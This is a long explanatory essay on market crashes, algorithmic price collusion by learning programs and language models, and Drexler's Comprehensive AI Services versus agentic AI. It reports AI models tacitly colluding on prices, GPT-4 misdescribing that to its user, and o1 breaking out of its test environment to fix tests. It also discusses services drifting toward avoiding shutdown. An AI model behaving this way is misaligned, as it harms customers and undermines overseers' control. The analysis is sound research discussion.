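Testing the eighth server alone would have revealed Knight's fault, but testing any one fast trader in 2010 would not have revealed the risk of a crash, because traders that each passed could still be dangerous in combination. The 2010 selling algorithm is a less clear case. One could call it faulty because it had no price limit, but its rule had a sensible purpose and became dangerous only when buyers disappeared and volume stopped being a good guide to demand.

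The losses were also distributed differently. Knight's programs bought high and sold low, and other firms' programs profited by trading with them. The market contained a badly broken component, mainly at its owner's expense. Containing a problem is harder when the market's parts are working normally and all respond to the same price.

### Safeguards and newer kinds of AI

Regulators responded to the 2010 crash mainly by restricting the prices at which shares could be quoted or traded. SIFMA describes two of the changes. In November 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, which are offers at absurd prices such as a penny or $100,000. Market makers had used them to meet their duty to quote, without expecting to trade. The SEC also introduced price bands for individual shares, known as limit up-limit down, which block trades too far from recent prices. Both rules work even when there is no time to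 find out why a price is moving.

They don't keep buyers in the market. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, the number of orders near the current E-mini price fell by about 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. CME Group argues that order book depth can mislead by itself, and that one should also measure how far trades move the price. This seems fair, since offers can reappear as fast as traders accept them. But offers that reappear only while programs keep running can also vanish, as they did in 2010.

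Cryptocurrency markets had a more direct example of automated selling on 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump announced further tariffs on China. Crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. A customer who puts up $10 to hold $100 of a currency has nothing left after a 10% fall, so the exchange's software sells the position before that point. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger the forced sale of another customer's position. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted over $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours. On the exchange Binance, a token meant to be worth a dollar briefly traded at about 65 cents, while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so a shortage of buyers there led to more forced sales. Binance later compensated some customers. Some of the fall would have happened without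 automated selling, because the tariffs were real news.

Most of the programs in these episodes followed fixed rules. Central banks are now asking what happens if systems that learn replace them. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. Neither risk requires malice or a plan for the whole market. Learning systems might also keep prices favourable to themselves without agreeing to do so.

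The evidence so far on whether AI traders would herd is mixed. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, gave language models a laboratory task in which people tend to copy earlier traders. The models relied more on their own information than people do, which should reduce herding, but they could be led to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. A laboratory task with simple choices differs greatly from a real market, where many firms may use the same model. AI also still seems to have limited autonomy in finance. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of British financial firms were using AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

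### Whether a market wants anything, and who can stop it

People often describe price movements by saying that a market is nervous or has panicked. These are useful summaries, but a market works very differently from a person. It has no place where it forms a view of the economy. Matching software ranks orders by price and time, and separate firms do the rest of the work.

A market can price nearly anything people trade, and the price often reflects more knowledge than any expert has. But a market can't explain a contract or notice that one cent is a ridiculous price for a share in a large company. Trading leaves a constant record of what happened, but not why. Regulators needed almost five months to publish their reconstruction of a 36-minute event, and more data doesn't always help. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that official investigators found no clear, single cause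 for a sudden swing in American government bonds in October 2014, even though they had data on individual participants.

Markets are even harder to count than control planes. Each exchange has its own order book, and the E-mini and the shares in its index trade in different places, but arbitrage usually keeps their prices moving together. On 6 May arbitrage spread the fall, but the recovery reached some shares much later.

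A market can lack a goal even when every participant has one, such as making a profit or hedging a risk. A Kubernetes spec gives the desired number of copies of a program, but no file gives a desired price for the E-mini. Even the safety bands are based on recent prices rather than a target. Economists can often predict the result of ordinary trading by treating a market as if it were trying to get goods to whoever will pay most for them. This assumption is less useful for predicting a crash, when the programs' reactions to one another matter more than what anyone wants to own.

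A market also has no instinct to survive, but it can be hard to stop. Knight could switch off its own servers and CME could pause its own futures, but neither could stop the rest of the market. Governments can close exchanges, but this traps people who urgently need to sell, and the prospect of a halt may make some traders sell sooner. The fastest events end before anyone can discuss them, so most halts also have to be automatic. Automatic safeguards add more components to the system, and in 2010 the safeguard for futures and the one for shares did not act together.

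## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Coupled programs can also produce a result that looks planned, unlike the 2010 crash, which almost nobody wanted. If two shops both charge high prices, and each responds to the other's discounts with its own until prices go back up, an observer would probably suspect a secret agreement. Economists have found that pairs of simple learning programs can arrive at this pricing pattern without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

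They call this collusion, but the word is contested. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Economists use the word more broadly, for sellers who keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts, whether or not they have agreed to. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a point about ordinary English, but customers pay the higher price whatever the behavior is called.

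### Two sellers and two tables of numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller maximized its profit in a single round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A company that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

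A separate program sets each seller's price, using a trial-and-error method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. A situation is just the pair of prices from the previous round, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the seller's total profit from charging that price in that situation, including later profit at a discount. Every round goes like this:

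1. Both programs choose a price at the same moment. Each takes the price with the highest entry in the current row, or sometimes a random price, which provides evidence about the alternatives.
2. Customers buy, and each program receives a figure for its own seller's profit.
3. Each program updates the one entry it has just used.

The update is

new entry = old entry + *α* × (profit + discounted best entry in the next row − old entry),

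where *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and is 0.15 in the main experiment. To take invented numbers, suppose the old entry is 500, the profit is 28, and the best entry in the next row is worth 482 after discounting. The total is 510, so the entry moves 15% of the way there, to 501.5.

All choices are random at first. After 100,000 rounds, about 67% still are, and after a million, about 2% are. The programs start with no information about customers and have no way to communicate. They are coupled only because each seller's price affects the other's sales and becomes part of the other's next situation.

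To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues define the profit gain as

(observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. In an invented example with a competitive profit of 20, a monopoly profit of 30 and an observed profit of 28, the gain is (28 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.8.

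The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 1,000 sessions of each. They measured profits once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across these combinations, and 85% in the one they studied most closely. Both sellers ended up charging the same steady price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, their prices differed, cycled, or did both.

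### A forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that the programs are sustaining them, because the programs might not have learned that a cut would be profitable. To find out, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to undercut the other for one round, and then let both resume their learned strategies.

The other program cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program charged about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, and lost about 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

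After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before raising them again. This looks more like punishment than a drift back to a resting point, which would not explain the further drop. The program that had made the cut joined in the punishment as soon as it regained control of its price.

An example with invented profits shows why punishment keeps prices up. Suppose each seller earns 28 a round at the high price. One undercuts and earns 33, then earns 22, 25 and 27 over the next three rounds as prices fall in response and then recover. It gains 5 in the first round but loses 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 over the next three. A program that counts only the current round's profit would still undercut, and a program with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a rival for undercutting.

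When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight their pricing programs gave to the next round's profit to 0.35, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse price steps alone can account for about 12%. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. So the designers supplied what the programs needed to punish price cuts, memory and a weight on later profit, but they didn't write a rule that combined them.

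### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany requires petrol stations to publish their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this to study real pricing programs. Two of the four researchers explain the method in a shorter article (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They measured how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

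Stations that adopt pricing programs may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at one station. They estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. An earlier draft, listed under Assad, put the figure at 9%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

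In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software wasn't simply better at finding profitable prices. After adoption, stations in the two- and three-station areas were also more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast responses make undercutting less attractive, because a discount that used to win customers for a day may now win them for only a few minutes.

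This looks a lot like the simulation, but it has at least two other explanations. Several stations may have used the same supplier's program, which could have passed information between them. Harrington (2024) notes that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. Or the stations may have used simple programs that react to rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that such programs can raise prices even when every firm is competing. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms involved. The study is good evidence that the effect depends on how the programs interact, but weaker evidence that they learned to collude.

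### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set each seller's prices in nearly the same simulated market. Each round, the model received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself the round before. It was not told how customers behave or that its rival was also a program.

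The researchers ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. One repeated that aim, while the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the instructions that only repeated the aim led to profits close to the monopoly level. GPT-4 already gave the information about undercutting when asked, so the difference came from emphasis rather than new information.

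Some of the model's notes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much.

The evidence of punishment is weaker for language models than for Q-learning. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, the model's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower when the rival's price fell by 10 cents. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about business, so they may have learned to avoid price wars from that writing instead of discovering during play that price cuts are unprofitable. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training causes the behavior.

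In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was 4.90 ÷ 11.46, or about 43%. This is well above zero but well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily set higher prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related research in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the markets between them without communicating directly.

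Asking a model whether it would lead a seller to collude is not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers asked GPT-4, it answered no. That may be true if collusion means explicit agreement, as most people would probably understand it, but a shopkeeper could easily take the answer to mean that prices would be competitive.

### Traders that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies the question in financial markets. It uses Q-learning programs as speculators in a simulated market. The simulation is a repeated version of a standard trading game from 1985, as Yang (2025) explains in comments on the paper. The speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. If one of them buys heavily, the price rises and reveals some of that information, so together they earn more if they all hold back.

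The programs learned to hold back from trading aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this. One was the use of price triggers, which occurred when prices had little random noise and many investors paid little attention to information. The programs held back until a price movement suggested that somebody had traded aggressively. This is similar to how the sellers punished price cuts.

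Under other conditions, the cause was a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a large order would earn 10 on average, but loses 20 on its first few trials because other people's trades happen to move the price the wrong way. The program's estimate for large orders falls so low that it stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and profit. In another version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the overall effect to both artificial intelligence and "stupidity", and someone who saw only the profits couldn't tell which was at work.

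### How far the results hold

Over-pruning is one example of a general objection to this research, that high prices may be a by-product of bad learning. An older study of Q-learning by Waltman and Kaymak supports this objection. Their programs raised prices even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so punishment couldn't work. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found that results depend heavily on how a program learns. The team behind the 2020 experiment replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had studied programs that explore mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

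The forced price cuts are a better reply. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's choices were the best possible response to the other's, and in the rest the average loss from imperfect choices was tiny. Programs that kept prices high only by mistake could have gained much more by cutting them.

Slow learning is a more serious problem. At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years with a new price every five minutes. Few firms would tolerate random prices for even a small part of that time. But profits start to rise much earlier, and rounds in financial markets are far shorter. Language models also avoid most of the delay, since they reached high prices within 300 rounds.

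The simulated markets are also very simple. Calvano and colleagues made theirs more complicated in several ways, one at a time:

| Change to the two-seller market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

People in laboratory markets seldom collude without talking when there are three or more sellers, though results in some newer experiments were closer to the programs'. Real markets combine many of these complications, and nobody has shown that the effect persists under all of them together. A seller that keeps its price high can also earn less than a more aggressive rival. When Fish and colleagues gave the two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less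 and earned more.

Learning programs can collude without anyone intending it, at least in simple markets with few sellers. No one knows how often this happens in real markets, but the German study is the best evidence so far that it might matter there.

### A pattern that belongs to the pair

Neither Q-learning program has the goal of keeping prices high. Each program's table contains estimates of its own seller's profit and has no entry for the two sellers' combined profit. An engineer could read all 3,375 entries in one table and still be unable to say what the sellers will charge, because that also depends on the other table.

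Calvano and colleagues split up pairs of pricing programs that had settled into collusion and gave each program a new partner. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then learned to collude in less than a tenth of the original time, but with somewhat lower profits. Each program had kept something useful from its earlier experience, but most of the coordination had depended on its original partner.

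Treating the pair as one company that wants high prices predicts fairly well that prices will stay up and recover after a cut. It works less well when one seller has much lower costs. A single owner would shift sales towards the cheaper producer to increase total profit, but the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gains and left total profit lower.

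Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in simulated markets, which they can't do with a human manager. But a program that colludes with its usual rival may compete normally against an unfamiliar one, so the authorities would need to test each program with the rival programs it actually faces.

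## Drexler's proposal: superintelligence as a set of AI services

Control planes, markets and pricing programs can all behave in complicated ways with no mind in charge, but each can do only a few kinds of task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large enough collection of automated parts could do every kind. He expects AI to develop as a growing set of services, each a task that a system performs for a person or another program. He calls the end point Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

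In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people who use it tend to mean an agent, a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach a goal. In his proposal, a set of services can produce agents but doesn't need one at its centre.

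The report grew out of documents Drexler shared with AI safety researchers between 2016 and 2018, just before language models came to dominate AI. We can therefore treat it as a forecast and partly check it against what has happened since.

### Minds as a special case

Writers such as Bostrom try to avoid anthropomorphism by modelling an advanced AI as a rational agent that could have almost any goal and pursues it efficiently. Drexler thinks this only partly succeeds, because the rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Even without human values, moods and limits, it still has goals, considers the world and decides what to do, as a mind does for an animal. Bostrom describes human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler responds that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

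Drexler lists five assumptions about advanced AI that forecasters often carry over from biology: that it will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the wider world. Animals needed these traits to survive, but software doesn't need them.

This is a good argument against assuming that an advanced AI must be mind-like, but a weaker one against worrying about an AI that is. A system that planned well towards a long-term goal would be dangerous wherever the idea of it came from, and Drexler doesn't claim that such systems are impossible.

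Drexler also objects that definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, we would still call the engineer intelligent. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but software developers separate them routinely. A maker of self-driving cars can collect data from its whole fleet, train a better version centrally, test it, and send it to every car, without any car learning as it drives.

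A superintelligent service could therefore stay fixed between updates, so testers could examine the same version that clients would use. But a fixed program can still fail in situations its testers never tried. The frozen copy of KataGo played superhuman Go without learning, yet it kept losing to the same trick. Learning is also harder to separate from use in language models, because a model that never changes can write notes to itself and act on them later, as the GPT-4 sellers did.

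### Translation, a bounded task

Drexler's favourite example of a safe service is translation. A good translator needs to know about law, sport, chemistry and human motives, so superhuman knowledge would improve translations. But however much a translator knows, the job is still to take in one text and return another, and it ends there.

Drexler uses this to limit Bostrom's argument that many different goals would give a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Those reasons apply when the goal concerns the indefinite future, but surviving until next year wouldn't help a program translate one sentence now. By Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, even a superintelligence could have a goal this small. Drexler adds that training a component to be fast and accurate tends to remove whatever doesn't help with its task, including any planning for world domination.

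A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Producing the best possible translation of a page may also be unbounded, unlike translating it within two seconds on a particular computer. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks come with limits, since clients don't want to wait or pay forever.

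*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a case that poses a problem for this view. OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Breaking out was a way to finish a narrow, temporary task, and nothing in the example requires a long-term goal. Bounded tasks may therefore remove the incentive for grand plans but leave plenty of incentive for small violations, which could still do a lot of damage if the system is very capable.

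### How services could add up to general ability

Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. When a client asks for something that no existing service can do, development services build one that can. They interpret the request, clarify it with the client if needed, propose a design, train and test the new system, and monitor and upgrade it. The services together have general ability, even though no single program needs to be able to do everything.

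The arrangement still needs a way to match tasks to services. Borg can run almost any program but can't identify which one suits an unfamiliar problem. Drexler suggests giving every task and service a position in a space with many dimensions, with similar ones close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. Online shops already match searches to products in roughly this way.

Here is an invented example with only two dimensions, language and chemistry, each scored from 0 to 10. The task is to translate a chemistry textbook, at position (8, 6). The distance to a service at position (*x*, *y*) is

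√((*x* − 8)² + (*y* − 6)²).

| Service | Language | Chemistry | Distance from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General translator | 9 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Reaction predictor | 2 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Science translator | 8 | 5 | 1.0 |

The system sends the request to the science translator. If that service didn't exist, the nearest one would be more than 5 away, and the system could treat that as a gap and pass the request to a development service.

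Matching tasks to services is probably the easier half of the problem. Designing a bridge combines geology, structural calculation, cost and local politics, so it doesn't correspond to a single point in such a space. Something has to divide the project into tasks and check that the results fit together. Drexler says that coordination is just another service, and firms do employ managers for it. But that service would have to handle much of the difficulty of general intelligence, and one that could coordinate any project might look a lot like the general agent he wants to do without.

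### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers pictured one AI rewriting its own program. Drexler thinks the explosion could happen without any such AI:

1. AI research already consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for network designs, building benchmarks and designing chips.
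2. Researchers automate these tasks one by one. By 2017 programs could find good network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.
3. The tools improve one another. A better training method produces a better chip-design program, and the resulting chips speed up the next round of training.
4. People gradually move from doing the technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.
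5. Automation eventually covers nearly all AI research, including the building of the research tools. The technology now improves itself, but no program in the process has to modify itself.
6. The same tools can build whatever other services people ask for, until the set is comprehensive.

AlphaEvolve, which sped up the training of the models it runs on, is a small example of step 3.

The list is based on the argument that if AI can automate any human task, it can automate AI research, because AI research consists of human tasks. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise doesn't establish when tasks will be automated or which will be automated last.

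Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes this as an intelligence explosion that comes before any single AGI agent. The order matters to Drexler's case for safety because an agent that appeared later would face superhuman security services and advisers, and the world would have no comparable defences if the agent appeared first. Drexler does not promise that the process will be slow, but he thinks people could supervise it from outside the main loop, because a new algorithm does nothing in the world until someone applies it. That seems right about the algorithm itself, but every improvement also makes later applications more powerful, and supervisors would have less time to study each one.

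### Whether many agents make one agent

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. According to Drexler, people in AI safety widely assumed that a group of such agents would in effect be one larger agent with its own utility function. He considers the case for this assumption extraordinarily weak. The conditions are so easy to meet that even a program that never acts meets them, and a group of agents can fail to meet them even if each member does.

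A standard voting puzzle shows why. Suppose three services each rank three bridge designs, and the system prefers whichever of any two designs most of the services rank higher.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Speed of building | C | A | B |

Each service is consistent, but A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function can represent the system's choices, because its numbers would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

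Drexler also wants some services to have opposed goals. One could propose plans while another succeeds only by finding faults in them. A client could question the critic without involving the proposer, which isn't possible if the two are really one agent.

All this shows that a collection of systems need not act as one agent, though a particular collection still might. The pricing programs had no joint goal, yet treating a pair of them as one company predicted their prices fairly well. Drexler argues that AI systems are most likely to collude when they are few and similar, meet repeatedly, and can see one another's actions. Collusion should be fragile among many different systems that each handle a single question and then forget it. The results of the pricing simulations are broadly consistent with this, since the programs colluded less when there were more sellers or when they had no memory.

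But designers have to choose those protective conditions. They are a natural choice for a panel of programs checking an engineering proposal, but much less so in business, where a company wants a service that remembers its customers and tracks its rivals' prices.

### Tools against agents

Drexler responds to two arguments that general agents are inevitable. The first is that AI that improves itself might turn into one, and his account of research addresses this. The second is that general agents might be so useful that someone is bound to build them. He argues that no task needs every ability at once, so services, including agents with limited jobs, could deliver everything people want from a general agent.

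*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, is the best-known reply to arguments of this kind. Gwern is responding to a stricter proposal, which he credits to Holden Karnofsky, that AI should only give advice. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both work out the best action, but a tool only displays it, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

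Gwern's economic argument is that people slow things down. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a decision needs, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by at most

1 ÷ *h*.

If staff account for half of a trading firm's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, and it will lose to a firm that removes its staff. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

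He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and which experiment to run next. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to give its answer, so he thinks the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

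Both arguments are strong against a rule that AI may only advise. They are weaker against Drexler's proposal, which accepts automatic control where speed matters, as in trading and missile defence, and includes agents among its services. Much of what Gwern counts as agency also fits inside a bounded service. For example, a program can choose its own training examples without acting on anything else. The two disagree mainly about whether the scope of such systems will keep growing. Gwern thinks competition will widen it until people no longer control anything important, while Drexler thinks customers will mostly buy systems that do one job well.

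Drexler's strongest case for a limit concerns strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also list excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. A strategy that takes years to plan can still allow a very fast response, as American nuclear strategy does. Senior decision-makers would therefore gain little by giving up their authority, and they have obvious reasons to keep it.

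This explains why leaders would keep the right to decide, but it gives less reason to think their decisions would matter. Gwern points out that people who rely on a system lose the skill to check it, as drivers do with satellite navigation. A minister who always picks the system's top option keeps her authority in name only. Even a system that only gives advice can affect the world once enough people follow it. For example, drivers who all take the route an app recommends can cause a traffic jam.

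*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same dispute, makes a more abstract argument. If an owner asks a tool for the most effective plan that the owner's resources allow, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the best of them. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act as an agent. The owner could refuse or ask for plans that exclude this option, but an owner with competitors might well accept.

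### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler says AI services could be dangerous too. They could help criminals and hostile governments, disrupt employment, and supply entertainment that people keep choosing even though it harms them. They would also make it easier to build the dangerous general agents he thinks are unnecessary. He expects someone to build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to.

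He is particularly concerned about open-ended goals such as making money. He imagines a learning system with full access to the internet, instructed to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then plant false news or crash a power grid. Every ability in this example could come from a service that is harmless when others use it.

Drexler accepts that services could also combine into an agent that nobody planned, and says there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He expects a set of services to drift towards some of the aims that Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence. Useful software stays in use, so the programs that survive will tend to be ones that avoid being scrapped. Competition improves technology, and profitable services attract more computing power. He calls these drifts tropisms, after the way plants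 grow towards light, and says the global economy already has them without having a will.

The comparison with an economy is only partly comforting. People can find it very hard to stop an economy from doing something harmful but profitable, and its lack of a will doesn't make this easier. Because there is no will behind it, a regulator would gain nothing by searching for a hidden plan, but changing what gets rewarded might work. To tell whether a particular set of services has become an agent and is no longer just drifting, one needs to test whether treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour better than studying its parts does.

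### How the forecast has fared

Drexler expected specialised systems to do specialised work. He wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. His expectation now looks wrong for a large share of office work, because companies use the same few language models to translate, write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions.

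One of Drexler's own examples was a Google network trained to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It came reasonably close to the best single-pair networks without being any larger. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations in the network whatever their language, and learning one language pair apparently didn't interfere much with learning another. Drexler put more weight on another Google translation system, in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks that had become specialised during training. A general model can therefore contain specialists, but nobody designs, tests or replaces them individually, and Drexler's argument for safety depends heavily on people being able to do this with components.

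Some specialised programs are still in use. Stockfish plays chess, and Borg schedules Google's work without using a language model. Businesses also give general models limited roles, with particular instructions, tools and permissions. Drexler defined services by what they do, not how they work, so one model in a thousand roles could still count as a thousand services. This definition saves the theory but also weakens it, because the theory rules out very little if it fits both a thousand programs and one.

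Drexler has since revised several of these views. Four years after the report, he said that its general picture still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had come to think that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one broad model to many jobs. He accepted that language models weaken his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated to build. He thought general agents seemed closer than before and were likely to arrive even though services reduce their value. He also warned that a model able to play many characters could play a dangerous one. He still saw no good argument for preferring one powerful agent to a structure of agents with limited tasks.

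His account of AI research has proved more accurate. In the afterword to his report, Drexler wrote that the automation of research was still exceeding his expectations, particularly in the search for network designs. Since then, developers have used language models to write training examples for other models and to judge a model's answers during training, both of which people used to do. AlphaEvolve automates another part of the research, but people still give it the problem and the scoring test. The figures on how much this helps come from the laboratories themselves. DeepMind, for example, claims that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

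The time spent on other tasks limits how much automating a single task can speed up research. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's week, making it instantaneous would still leave the other 60%, so by Gwern's formula research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

The automation so far is close to steps 2 to 4 of Drexler's route. Each new model is the product of many people and programs, and no model is rewriting itself. But Drexler did not expect a single family of models to do so many of the tasks. He wanted different systems to check one another because they would be unlikely to share the same faults. If a laboratory instead uses one model both to write training examples for the next model and to judge that model's answers, the copies doing these two tasks may well share faults.

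## Scenarios of an economy run by automated companies

Drexler says the global economy drifts towards certain outcomes without having a will. Some writers make the bolder claim that economies, firms and governments are already superintelligent. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, argued this in a talk in November 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have abilities that individuals lack.

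One of his examples was kaizen, a system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers on the line received carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own steps without having to learn everything about making a car.

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, makes a more careful version of the argument. Markets, bureaucracies and computers can all process more information than a person can, because they reduce the world to narrow inputs such as prices, entries on forms, or bits. Danzig thinks this simplification also explains the faults they share, including rigidity and a lack of common sense. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls such institutions "slow-AI" systems.

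### Why an organisation of people falls short

Whether these institutions count as superintelligent depends on which tasks we test. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that we should judge an organisation only on skills relevant to its goals, so an oil company's inability to compose music would not matter. But by that standard Stockfish is superintelligent too, since its only task is to play chess.

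The post also quotes a reply by Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher. Like Bostrom, he thought organisations were less versatile than people, and he added that they share many of their members' limits. For example, each member's brain has to fit inside a skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The post answers that an organisation's computers can fill warehouses too. This is true, but more computers may not help much with difficult judgements if people still make them.

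Organisations do best at work that divides well. Ten thousand clerks can check ten thousand tax returns at once, but they can't necessarily find a proof that is too hard for any one of them to follow. If a tenth of a project requires one person to hold the whole design in mind, extra staff can make the project at most ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law, the formula Gwern applied to human approval. In an online discussion of whether markets are superintelligent, one writer imagined fifteen housecats trading with one another. The cats might specialise and all be better off, but they wouldn't learn abstract mathematics.

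Genewein and colleagues make this limit explicit. Their definition requires an ASI to outperform large groups of experts, so it would have to outperform a well-run organisation of people.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) add that markets and bureaucracies only work because individual people can notice changes in the world, revise their beliefs and come up with new goals. The prices that Hayek admired summarise what people have learned, so they would be of little use if nobody were learning.

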